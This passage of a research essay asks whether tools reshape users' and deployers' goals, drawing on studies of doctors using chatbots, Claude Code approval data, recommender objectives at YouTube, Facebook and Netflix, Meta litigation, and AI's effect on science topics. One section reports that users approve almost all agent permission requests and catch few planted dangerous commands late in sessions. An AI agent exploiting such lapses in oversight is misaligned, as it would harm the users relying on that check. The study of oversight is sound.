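This is evidence against the idea that doctors generally copy what a model writes, but it's weaker evidence about whether they would notice its mistakes. The chatbot's reports openly contradicted the specialists' notes in only 3–6% of cases, and nobody planted errors. When the advice is nearly always what a doctor would have written anyway, you can't tell whether the doctor copied it. The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds reading each report.

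Doctors can also rely on AI too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomly gave some doctors access to GPT-4. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, this did not significantly improve their reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. A later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement. Doctors evidently don't always defer to a model when its answer is better, and experiments that plant errors detect only the cases where doctors defer when they shouldn't.

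### Approving less and interrupting more

These trials last about an hour or follow doctors through single consultations, so they don't show how people supervise an agent over hundreds of sessions. The best data on that come from a developer, Anthropic, whose *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did it in more than 40%.

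Experienced users also interrupted the agent mid-work more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts to when it stops.

On the pessimistic reading, people get used to the agent and stop checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that paid testers caught about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests. A user who already approves almost everything may turn on auto-approval just to avoid clicking.

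Anthropic prefers another reading, in which experienced users supervise better by watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something goes wrong, rather than approving every step. Software suits this approach because people can run and test the code. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. We might expect worse results if people were simply neglecting their work.

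The rise in interruptions supports this reading less than it appears to. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by withholding approval. Once they switch to auto-approval, they can stop it only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise even if users were no more attentive than before. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

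Selection matters here as well, because people chose how long to keep using Claude Code, and those who reached 750 sessions presumably liked it more than those who gave up after ten. Anthropic also raises the possibility that some users wanted auto-approval from the start and only found the setting later. Testing new and experienced users on the same planted errors, each with their usual settings, would show much more about vigilance than counting interruptions.

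### Accepting answers and choosing tasks

Automation bias affects how well people pursue a goal, and it can do great harm without changing the goal. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating still wants to find cancers, and a programmer who stops approving each command still wants the program to work. For the thesis to hold, people would also have to let machines influence which tasks they think are worth doing, and very few experiments measure whether they do.

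The cheating experiments give some evidence about what participants value, because they had to choose between honesty and money. But here too, the interface changed how easy it was to cheat, so a change in cheating may not reflect a change in values.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested this more directly. Participants entered a lottery for £97, which they were told was real money, and decided how much of the prize they would keep and how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, with another person or not at all. The decision was about ends, and a donation cost the same in every group, so cost could not easily have explained a shift. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed what they did with the money.

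The experiment assigned about 150 people to each group, so it could have missed a small effect. The chatbot also gave people only an opinion about donating, not a new ability to do anything. The null result is therefore evidence against the idea that AI changes people's goals by talking to them, but it doesn't show whether new tools change them. However, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that people's moral decisions shifted towards an algorithm's in an experiment that divided 165 people among a control group and three other groups. Those groups were small, and a moral judgement in a laboratory may be easier to change than a decision about real money.

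The Chinese hospital trial suggests how people may use the time a tool saves. With the chatbot, the average consultation fell from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. Participating specialists saw about 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside the trial, though they could have spent the extra time on difficult patients. Tao and colleagues matched the two groups by specialty, shift and job title but did not assign doctors at random, so other differences may have contributed. A crowded waiting room would be enough to explain the choice, without any change in what the doctors valued. Patients who had used the chatbot rated their doctors as more attentive, so the faster pace didn't leave them worse off, at least by their own account.

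Coding sessions provide some evidence about who decides what an agent does. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) divides the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions into planning and execution. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions. This suggests that people mostly keep control of what to do and delegate how to do it. But planning decisions include "what counts as done", which is close to an operative goal, and Claude made about 30% of planning decisions.

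The mix of work also changed over the seven months of data. Fixing broken code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while writing and data analysis rose from about 10% to 20%. Users may have come to want different things as the agent improved, or they may have always wanted data analysis and could now get it. New users with different jobs could also have changed the mix.

A more basic limitation of session data for this question is that they begin after someone has decided to use the agent. If a caseworker stops planning visits to the food bank because the agent can't help with them, there is no session to analyse. A small laboratory version of the withdrawal test from the first section could capture that choice. Researchers would give people two worthwhile tasks and an agent that helps with only one, then remove the agent and see how they divide another hour between the tasks.

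## Recommender systems and the goals of the companies that ran them

Laboratory sessions last an hour, whereas YouTube and Facebook have used the same kind of tool for well over a decade. Both rely on recommender systems, which choose and order the videos or posts each user sees. A recommender isn't an AI agent in the sense used so far, because it can only pick from what other people have made. But its engineers have to give it something to maximise, and emails, published targets and court testimony show a good deal about what the two companies then pursued.

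### YouTube gives up on views

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the team was using machine learning to get as many clicks as possible, and views soared. Goodrow describes the problem in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If they then tried and abandoned three more videos, the system counted four views as a success.

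The team decided that the time people spent watching was a better estimate of how much they valued a video. On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations, and daily views fell by about 20% in a day. The number of visitors stayed the same, and watch time rose. Some people who had earned advertising money from misleading videos called to complain that YouTube was broken.

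Goodrow also had a commercial reason for the change, because YouTube can show more advertisements to people who watch for longer. The change stood to benefit both viewers and advertising revenue, so we can't tell from the decision alone which mattered more to the company.

Late in 2012, YouTube's leaders set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level then. John Doerr tells this story in *Measure What Matters* (2018), a book on corporate goal-setting that includes Goodrow's own account. YouTube reached the target in 2016. Goodrow celebrated in a blog post, *You know what's cool?*, where he wrote that the billion hours represented people's enjoyment of the videos. In his 2015 interview with Business Insider, he had called watch time a better estimate of value than clicks. The post doesn't mention that this estimate could be wrong, although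 few companies would bring that up in a celebration.

YouTube did not always put its watch-time target first. Goodrow recalls in Doerr's book that the company stopped recommending some tabloid-style videos, including one with a picture of a baby in a cooking pot. Watch time fell by half a percent over the first three weeks, but the company kept the change. This is only one example, and Goodrow had a reason to choose a flattering one, but it shows that YouTube's managers could sometimes tell the difference between more watch time and a better service, and act on it.

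### How the ranking model learned to predict watch time

Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), explain in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* how YouTube built watch time into its software. One neural network picks a few hundred videos that might suit a user from a library of millions. Another network scores these, and YouTube shows the user the ones with the highest scores.

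The engineers trained the ranking network on records of which videos YouTube had shown to people, whether they clicked, and how long they watched. Suppose YouTube shows a video N times and k of those showings lead to a click. A standard method called logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, which are k/(N − k). Covington and colleagues changed this by giving each click a weight equal to the time the person spent watching, while each showing without a click had a weight of 1. The network then learns something different:

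weighted odds = total time watched / (N − k)

The average watch time per showing is the total time watched divided by N. Most showings don't lead to a click, so N − k is close to N, and the weighted odds are close to the average watch time. Here is how this might work for the two fight videos, with invented numbers:

| | Man talking about the punch | Footage of the fight |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 1,000 | 1,000 |
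| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Average time watched after a click | 30 seconds | 300 seconds |
| Odds of a click | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Weighted odds | 3.3 seconds | 12.5 seconds |
| Actual watch time per showing | 3 seconds | 12 seconds |

A network trained to predict clicks would put the misleading video first. With watch time as the weight, the real footage wins easily.

The method works for anything the company can express as a number for each recommendation it shows, but some numbers are much easier to use than others. To start with, the company must have the number in its logs. YouTube records watch time automatically, but nobody records whether a viewer was glad the next morning to have stayed up watching.

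The network also needs a very large number of examples, particularly for videos that few people watch. Although YouTube had surveys and thumbs-up buttons in 2016, Covington and colleagues trained the network that selects candidate videos on viewing records, which were orders of magnitude more numerous. If one view in a thousand led to a survey answer, a video with 5,000 views would provide 5,000 watch times but only five answers.

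Speed also matters, because people upload new videos all the time and engineers want to know within weeks whether a change has worked. YouTube made its final decisions about new models by testing them on live users and comparing measures such as clicks and watch time. Tests like these can miss slow effects. Meta's data scientists reported in 2022 that sending people fewer notifications reduced their use of Facebook at first, but increased it by the end of a year-long test. A team that had stopped the test after a few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion even about the measure it cared about.

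A learning system therefore makes a goal easier to pursue when the signal for it is immediate, plentiful and already in the logs, which is an affordance in the sense used earlier. But people choose the goal, as they did at YouTube, which had logs of both clicks and watch time. Likewise, the agent's log at the benefits office makes closed claims an easy target, but a manager still has to choose that target.

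### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's product teams would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Later that month he told investors that changes such as showing fewer viral videos had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%.

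To rank posts by this goal, Facebook measured meaningful interactions with a points system, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth one point. A reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, was worth five, as was resharing a post without adding text. A substantial comment or message was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how closely the people were connected.

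A long comment from a friend probably means more than a like, but two relatives insulting each other about an election would also earn 30 points a comment. The system could count comments much more easily than it could measure whether writing them made anyone better off.

Hagey and Horwitz report that Facebook's own researchers later found unhealthy side effects, especially in politics and news. Misinformation and violent content were unusually common among posts that people reshared. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had shifted to more negative posts because these now did better. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. Jonah Peretti, head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive material and put pressure on his staff to produce it.

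These reports suggest that the ranking influenced what other organisations did, including some that disliked the result. They are weaker evidence that it changed what those organisations valued. A party that attacked its opponents more often to reach voters may have kept the same political aims, and Peretti clearly had not come to think that divisive posts were good.

Data scientists at Facebook proposed removing the extra weight that the system gave to posts it predicted people would reshare many times. Facebook did this for political and health content in 2020. But according to an internal message that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it meant a material loss of "meaningful social interactions", the score that Facebook had adopted to stand for people's well-being. The company was now weighing that score against evidence that some of the interactions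 it counted were harmful. This looks like goal displacement, in which a measure becomes an end in itself.

Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and Hagey and Horwitz found that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Another possible explanation is that managers mainly wanted to reverse the decline. In that case, the score measured what they cared about all along, and well-being was only the official goal. Facebook replied that any ranking system can promote some objectionable content, and that its ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions.

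Facebook also changed the weights several times. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, Washington Post, 2021) reports that in 2020 the company reduced the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active on Facebook as before. So the company could have removed at least part of the harm earlier without losing the user activity that the score was supposed to protect.

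### What the courts heard

In March 2026, juries in two American states considered how these products affected young people. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $375 million for misleading the public about safety and failing to protect children from predators. A day later, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram, which Meta owns, from childhood. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), half of the award was punitive damages, and Meta was responsible for 70% of the total.

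American law protects internet companies from most claims about what their users post, so the woman's lawyers blamed the apps' design, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. The jury had to decide only whether the apps were a substantial factor in her problems.

The lawyers produced internal documents to show what Meta had wanted. The Cyprus Mail (2026) reported that in emails from 2014 and 2015, Zuckerberg set out aims to increase the time people spent on the app by double-digit percentages. One gave a figure of 12% for 2016, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026). Other documents contained goals to increase the time that 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, whose minimum age is 13. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) reports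 that when the lawyers asked about these, Zuckerberg said he did not remember the context of an email more than ten years old.

In a deposition for the New Mexico case, he said that Meta had treated time spent as "one of the major engagement goals" but had focused on other metrics since about 2017 (Fortune, 2026). He also argued in Los Angeles that people use a service more when it is valuable to them, and asked why anyone would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience.

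That argument resembles Goodrow's case for watch time, and it has some merit, because people tend to spend more time on things they like. But they also scroll through posts they later wish they had skipped, and a company that counts only minutes can't tell the difference. Zuckerberg's question has an obvious answer if the product is habit-forming, and the jury had to consider whether it was.

Both companies rejected the verdict. Google, YouTube's owner, said YouTube is a responsibly built streaming platform rather than a social media site. Meta argued at the trial that abuse and turmoil in the woman's family had caused her difficulties, as The Salt Lake Tribune's *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) reports. Meta also said teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app.

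The trial judge refused requests for a new trial in early June. Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed on 13 July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Appeals can take a long time, and the companies left their detailed arguments for later filings.

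In New Mexico, a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million in August, bringing the total to $942 million. The Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) reports that the judge also ordered Meta to limit the hours minors spend on its apps, and that Meta said it would appeal. A different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in October, but ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion for deceiving users about privacy* (2026) reports that this case was about privacy and content moderation policies.

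The verdicts and appeals won't settle where Meta's goals came from. The emails establish that the company was actually pursuing a numerical goal for time spent, and that the chief executive chose it knowingly. But Facebook had been running a news feed since 2006, so emails from 2014 can't show what its managers would have wanted without one.

### Experiments on engagement ranking

A company that ranked posts by engagement would have drifted from serving its users only if the ranking gave people something other than what they wanted. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether it did on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected about ten tweets from each person's usual feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, and about ten of the latest tweets from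 the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets.

Of the political tweets in the engagement feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Participants slightly preferred the tweets in the engagement feed overall, but not its political tweets, which also made them feel worse about their opponents.

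This result gives only mixed support to the view that engagement is a terrible measure. Ranking by engagement found tweets that people liked a little more on average. It did worst on politics, where people often reply to something because it annoys them. Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by whether users said they wanted to see them. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may have reinforced echo chambers, because people were less keen on tweets from the other political side.

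The earlier experiments on Meta's services were much larger. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to give some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. More than 23,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 21,000 on Instagram. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram than those who kept the usual ranking. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but the change did not significantly affect how polarised they were. Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranking may have been less harmful than usual.

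The fall in time spent shows why a company that sells advertising would find it hard to give up engagement ranking. But a company that already wanted people's attention would value the extra fifth of their time just as much, so the fall doesn't show that the ranking created the company's interest in time.

In two later experiments on X, researchers changed the ranking of posts. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents. Moving these posts up or down changed people's feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The researchers did this without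 X's help, so a feed can serve a different goal even if the company running it has not changed its goals.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a chronological or algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on made people use X more and moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but turning it off did not move those opinions back. People had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and kept following them afterwards.

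The result resembles path dependence, a useful warning for anyone planning to test an AI agent by withdrawing it. What a tool led people to set up, in this case a list of accounts, may continue to influence them after the tool is gone. Similarly, a benefits office that stopped using its agent could keep the reports and targets it had built around the agent's log.

All these experiments assigned rankings to users. The companies are the deployers, and nobody has randomly given recommender systems to some companies and not others. The experiments can therefore measure how far engagement is from what users want, but they can't show why a company chose to pursue engagement.

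### The system, the advertisers or the executives

One explanation for the companies' goals is that they came to want what their systems could optimise. This fits their choice of views, watch time and points for comments as targets, since a computer can log all three within seconds. Nobody set a target for how much people learned or how well they got on with their friends. The explanation also fits Facebook's reluctance to accept a lower score.

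But YouTube doesn't fit well with the explanation that people come to value whatever their tools do well. By 2011 its system was very good at producing views, yet Goodrow's team looked at how people were using the site, decided that views were a poor measure and accepted a large drop in them. Still, YouTube only moved from one measure it already logged to another, which suggests that the system limited the company's choice of goals more than it determined the choice.

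Another explanation is that advertising gave the companies an incentive both to build the systems and to pursue attention. Bergen and Shaw (2019), in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'*, point out that YouTube's business works best when as many people as possible spend as much time as possible there. Advertising explains why both companies wanted people's attention, which the recommender does not. A recommender could just as easily maximise the number of people who close the app satisfied after five minutes, if somebody recorded that and wanted it.

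However, advertising does not explain which measure each company chose. In 2015, Facebook counted a view whenever someone saw a video for at least three seconds, and had about 4 billion views a day. By then, YouTube considered views a bad measure and was maximising watch time. Both companies sold advertising and could have logged either number.

The remaining explanation is that executives intended the result. Zuckerberg's emails and the target of a billion hours both support this. These companies knew they were pursuing people's time, whereas the managers of the imaginary benefits office never decided to care less about outreach.

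Still, Zuckerberg could ask for 12% more time only because Facebook measured time precisely and had a system that could increase it. A newspaper editor in 1950 may well have wanted readers to linger, but could not have given the staff a target for minutes per reader. The emails show that executives chose the goal, but not whether they would have chosen it without these tools.

The three explanations therefore conflict only in part. Advertising probably explains why the companies wanted attention in general, and the recommender helped turn that interest into a precise goal that staff could pursue every day. Executives decided which measure to use and when to drop it. If this is right, the tools did influence the companies' operative goals, but advertising had already given the companies an incentive to pursue much the same goals. This isn't enough to support the thesis, which is that tools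 have this effect on deployers with different intentions.

### Services without advertisers

Comparing companies with different sources of income helps to separate the effects of recommender systems from those of advertising. Netflix is the most useful case because it relied on subscriptions while its technology changed. In 2006 it offered a million dollars to anyone who could improve its predictions of customers' star ratings by 10%. At the time it mainly sent out DVDs by post, so it knew which discs people ordered and how they rated them, but not whether they had watched them to the end.

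By the time a team won the prize in 2009, Netflix was streaming films over the internet and could record what people watched and when they stopped. Two of its engineers, Amatriain and Basilico (2012), explain in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 stars* that the company never used the full winning system, because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort and streaming had changed both the data and the task. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) write in *The Netflix Recommender System* that Netflix then wanted subscribers to stay, but also measured how many hours they watched, because people who watched more were less likely to cancel.

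Once Netflix could log viewing, it paid less attention to ratings and more to viewing, although its income still came from subscriptions. It had no advertisers to please, yet it adopted much the same measure as YouTube after acquiring much the same kind of log. This is better evidence for the influence of the tool than anything in YouTube's history.

The comparison isn't perfect, because streaming also changed Netflix's costs. A subscriber who rented many DVDs cost the company a lot in postage, and Netflix used to send scarce discs first to customers who rented less. An extra hour of streaming costs it very little. Heavy use went from a mild nuisance to a sign of a loyal customer, which would have given Netflix a good reason to measure viewing even if the recommender had no influence on anyone's goals.

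Gomez-Uribe and Hunt treat hours of viewing on Netflix as a sign that people will keep their subscriptions, and they also check cancellations. If an hour of viewing disgusted a subscriber enough to cancel, Netflix would lose by it, while a service funded by advertising would already have sold the advertisements. Two companies can therefore use the same measure but give it a different role in their goals.

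Public broadcasters have a mission set by law, and some carry no advertising at home. The BBC, which is funded through a licence fee, exists to inform, educate and entertain. Boididou and colleagues (2021), who built recommenders there, describe in *Building Public Service Recommenders* how they had editors help judge the recommendations and added editorial rules. The BBC paid for human judgement when a purely automatic score would have been cheaper, which suggests that a deployer's prior goals can influence how it uses a recommender.

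But the BBC also publishes figures for how many people it reaches and how long they spend with it. It began formal audience research in 1936, long before recommender systems existed. The licence fee itself gives the BBC a reason to count audiences, because a broadcaster that asks every household for money has to show that people use what it makes. So although the BBC is a good example of an organisation with a different mission, it still has an interest in attention.

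These cases give some support to the middle reading of the thesis, that tools shift the operative goals of deployers with different intents in the same direction. A subscription company moved towards watch time when watch time became easy to log. A public broadcaster also tracks audiences, though it did so before it had a recommender, and it has kept editors involved. The cases are few, and all of these organisations compete for the same people's time in the evening, which could push their goals in the same direction even without recommenders.

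### Revising the target

These goals kept changing, whatever the cause. YouTube changed its recommendations again in 2016 to focus on satisfaction, using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019 it had also introduced a measure called quality watch time, which was supposed to identify videos that did more than hold people's attention. Bergen and Shaw report that YouTube used its metrics to guide decisions about staff pay as well as software, so its operative goals changed, not only its public statements.

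The company was still deciding what "quality" meant. Likes and surveys could not define it, because the fans of an extremist channel like its videos. One channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its latest five videos. Groups of users could also organise to dislike a video they objected to. The software of the time could find every video about the moon landing, but was poor at quickly identifying those that claimed the landing was fake.

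YouTube partly solved the shortage of survey answers by predicting them. Goodrow's 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, explains that YouTube asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts watch time as valued only if the rating is four or five, and trains a model to estimate how everyone else would have answered. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube model that predicts several things at once, including clicks, watch time, likes and ratings. Engineers choose how much weight each prediction gets in the final score.

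Here the company wanted something its logs did not contain and built a way to measure it. This fits the ordinary view of tool use, in which people start with a goal and look for the means, and it counts against the strong reading of the thesis. YouTube kept its recommender throughout but changed its purpose. The strong reading could be defended only by treating each new model as a new tool, and it would then explain very little. Language models can now make many of the judgements about content that software could not make in 2019, so measuring quality should also be cheaper.

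Incentives may still have influenced YouTube's managers when they revised what the site maximised. Advertisers had boycotted the site in 2017 because their advertisements appeared beside offensive videos, and Bergen and Shaw describe the new measures as partly a way to favour videos that advertisers found acceptable. Advertising income had encouraged YouTube to maximise viewing time, and it also gave the company a reason to stop maximising viewing time alone.

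It is also hard to know how completely a company has given up an old goal. Zuckerberg testified that Meta no longer has goals for time spent. But KQ2 reports that the lawyers in Los Angeles showed a 2022 document of "milestones" that had average daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026. Zuckerberg said that these were not goals, only what Meta expected if it did good work. To tell whether the milestones were forecasts or targets, one would have to know whether anybody's bonus or promotion depended on reaching them, and what the teams did when use fell short.

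Meta's most recent revision came from a settlement with 52 attorneys general, which it agreed to on 26 August 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement, worth up to $17.1 billion, needed a court's approval. It includes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, add that teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed and that an independent auditor will have access to internal data. The settlement does not address infinite scroll.

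A limit like this restricts what Meta can do with teenagers' time, whether or not the company's goals change. About $5 billion of the settlement depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap being bound by similar rules and taking on comparable payments. If they are, Meta will also tighten its daily limit. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta urged its rivals to adopt similar measures. This suggests that Meta still cares about teenagers' time, since otherwise it would have less reason to worry about them spending it on other platforms.

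## AI tools and the choice of research topics

Scientists show what they chose to work on every time they publish a paper, while few companies publish such a record. Many scientists can also change topic when a new tool arrives. Two studies from 2026 used the record of published papers and seem to contradict each other. One found that AI was associated with a narrower range of topics, and the other found that AI moved research toward neglected topics.

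### Narrower topics in 41 million papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. It excluded computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to study scientists who use AI methods without developing them.

To identify AI-assisted work, they trained a language model on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as positive examples. It flagged about 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total. When tested on 1,320 papers labelled by experts, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that accounts for both missed AI papers and wrongly flagged ones.

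Another model placed each paper in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each field, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their average position c, and measured how far the most distant paper was from it:

knowledge extent = the largest distance between any paper and c

They did the same for 1,000 papers without AI and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. They also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. If ten papers cite one study, there are 45 possible links among them, so nine links would give a score of 20%. The score was 22% lower when the earlier work was an AI paper.

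The scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. But much of this advantage probably reflects which scientists take up AI. In a supplementary analysis, Hao and colleagues matched people with similar records in their first three years. By year ten, those who adopted AI in year three had about 24% more citations and 10% more papers a year than those who never did.

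Hao and colleagues think AI draws work toward areas rich in data. AI was more common in topics where papers often used words such as "data" and "dataset", and this correlation rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.43 since 2023. Funding and a topic's earlier impact had almost no correlation with AI use. According to *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026), the team suspects a feedback loop in which popular problems lead people to build large datasets, the datasets make AI useful, and the resulting advances attract more scientists to the same problems.

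Data can't be the whole explanation, however, because AI papers covered less ground even when the researchers compared topics with similar amounts of data.

### Did anybody change topic?

The 4.63% is a gap between two groups of papers, and it could exist even if no scientist had changed topics. Suppose geologists who study satellite images adopt AI, while those who study a few very old rocks do not. The AI papers would then cover a narrower range of topics, but geology as a whole would be as broad as before. To show that AI narrowed anyone's interests, researchers would need to compare the same scientists before and after they adopted it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

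A comment on the newsletter Programmable Mutter similarly argues that AI may suit a narrower set of areas to begin with. It also criticises the measurement, because a model that identifies AI papers will pick ones that share terms such as "neural network", and papers with a shared vocabulary will lie closer together in the space whatever their subjects.

A larger study eases the valid concern about vocabulary. *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) used a language model to extract the sentences about methods from the abstracts of 227 million works and judge whether each method was AI. This separated papers that use AI from those that only discuss it. The AI-supported work was again concentrated in a few topics, mostly with close ties to computer science and conventional statistics. But like the earlier study, this one compares papers that use AI with papers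 that don't, so it can't show that any researchers changed topics.

Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) points out that narrowing need not be bad either. Several teams working on one problem may check each other's results and solve it sooner.

Most of the tools in these papers were also very different from agents. Support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are often used on images, were among the most common. Hao and colleagues got consistent results for papers published since 2023, but they regard these as preliminary.

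### A sudden supply of protein structures

*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) studies a single tool with a clear arrival date, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists need to know the shape to understand what a protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2 predicts it from the sequence of amino acids. In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predicted structures for free, and a year later it had released more than 200 million.

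A prediction of a protein's structure added little if experimenters had already solved that structure, but it was new information otherwise. Hill and Stein therefore used the proteins with solved structures, about 8% of the more than 540,000 in their data, as a control group. They counted papers about each protein from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that reported structures.

Solved proteins had at least nine times as many papers on average as unsolved ones, so Hill and Stein compared rates of growth. For example, if papers on solved proteins rose from 1,000 to 1,100 and papers on unsolved ones rose from 100 to 132, the first group would have grown by a factor of 1.1 and the second by a factor of 1.32. That would be a relative increase of 20% for unsolved proteins, because 1.32 is 20% more than 1.1.

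Before 2021, research on solved and unsolved proteins grew at about the same rate. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on solved ones, and by 35–40% by 2024. A general boom in protein research should have increased both similarly, so any other cause would have to favour unsolved proteins and start at about the same time. The result also can't be explained by keen adopters choosing the tool, because everyone got the predictions at once and Hill and Stein compared proteins rather than users and non-users.

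They also checked whether the new papers cited AlphaFold. Papers on unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often, which supports their explanation. But only about 2% of all the papers cited it, so most of the extra research must have been done by people who used the predictions without citing them, or have had some other cause.

Experimenters kept depositing new protein structures at the same rate after the release of AlphaFold, a free tool that could do something close to their job. More than 60% of the structures deposited near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so experimenters were not just finishing old projects. Hill and Stein suggest that experts may prefer the work they trained for, which fits Merton's remarks on pride in one's craft. But experiments may also still be needed, because AlphaFold's predictions contain errors and usually show a protein in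 its default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a drug binds to it.

Early drug research did not shift toward the newly predicted proteins either, though the estimate is imprecise and companies leave much of this work unpublished. There still seems to be plenty to explore, since approved drugs target only about 15% of the roughly 4,500 proteins that drugs might act on. Hill and Stein think the missing step may be basic research on what these proteins do in disease, so a tool that removes one obstacle may not make the whole job much easier.

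### Tools that reward data and tools that supply it

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) offers a model that can reconcile the two studies. In it, a scientist picks the project with the highest expected payoff, which is the chance of success times the value of the discovery, minus the cost. A tool's effect on that choice depends on where it raises the chance of success most. For a data-reinforcing tool, that is in subjects that already have a lot of evidence, and for a frontier-expanding tool, it is where evidence is thin.

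In an invented example with equal costs, a cautious scientist and an adventurous one both value a result on a familiar protein at 1. The cautious scientist values a result on a novel protein at 4, and the adventurous one values it at 6.

| Tool | Chance of success (familiar / novel) | Payoff, familiar protein | Payoff, novel protein (cautious) | Payoff, novel protein (adventurous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
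| None | 50% / 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Data-reinforcing | 75% / 11% | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Frontier-expanding | 55% / 20% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

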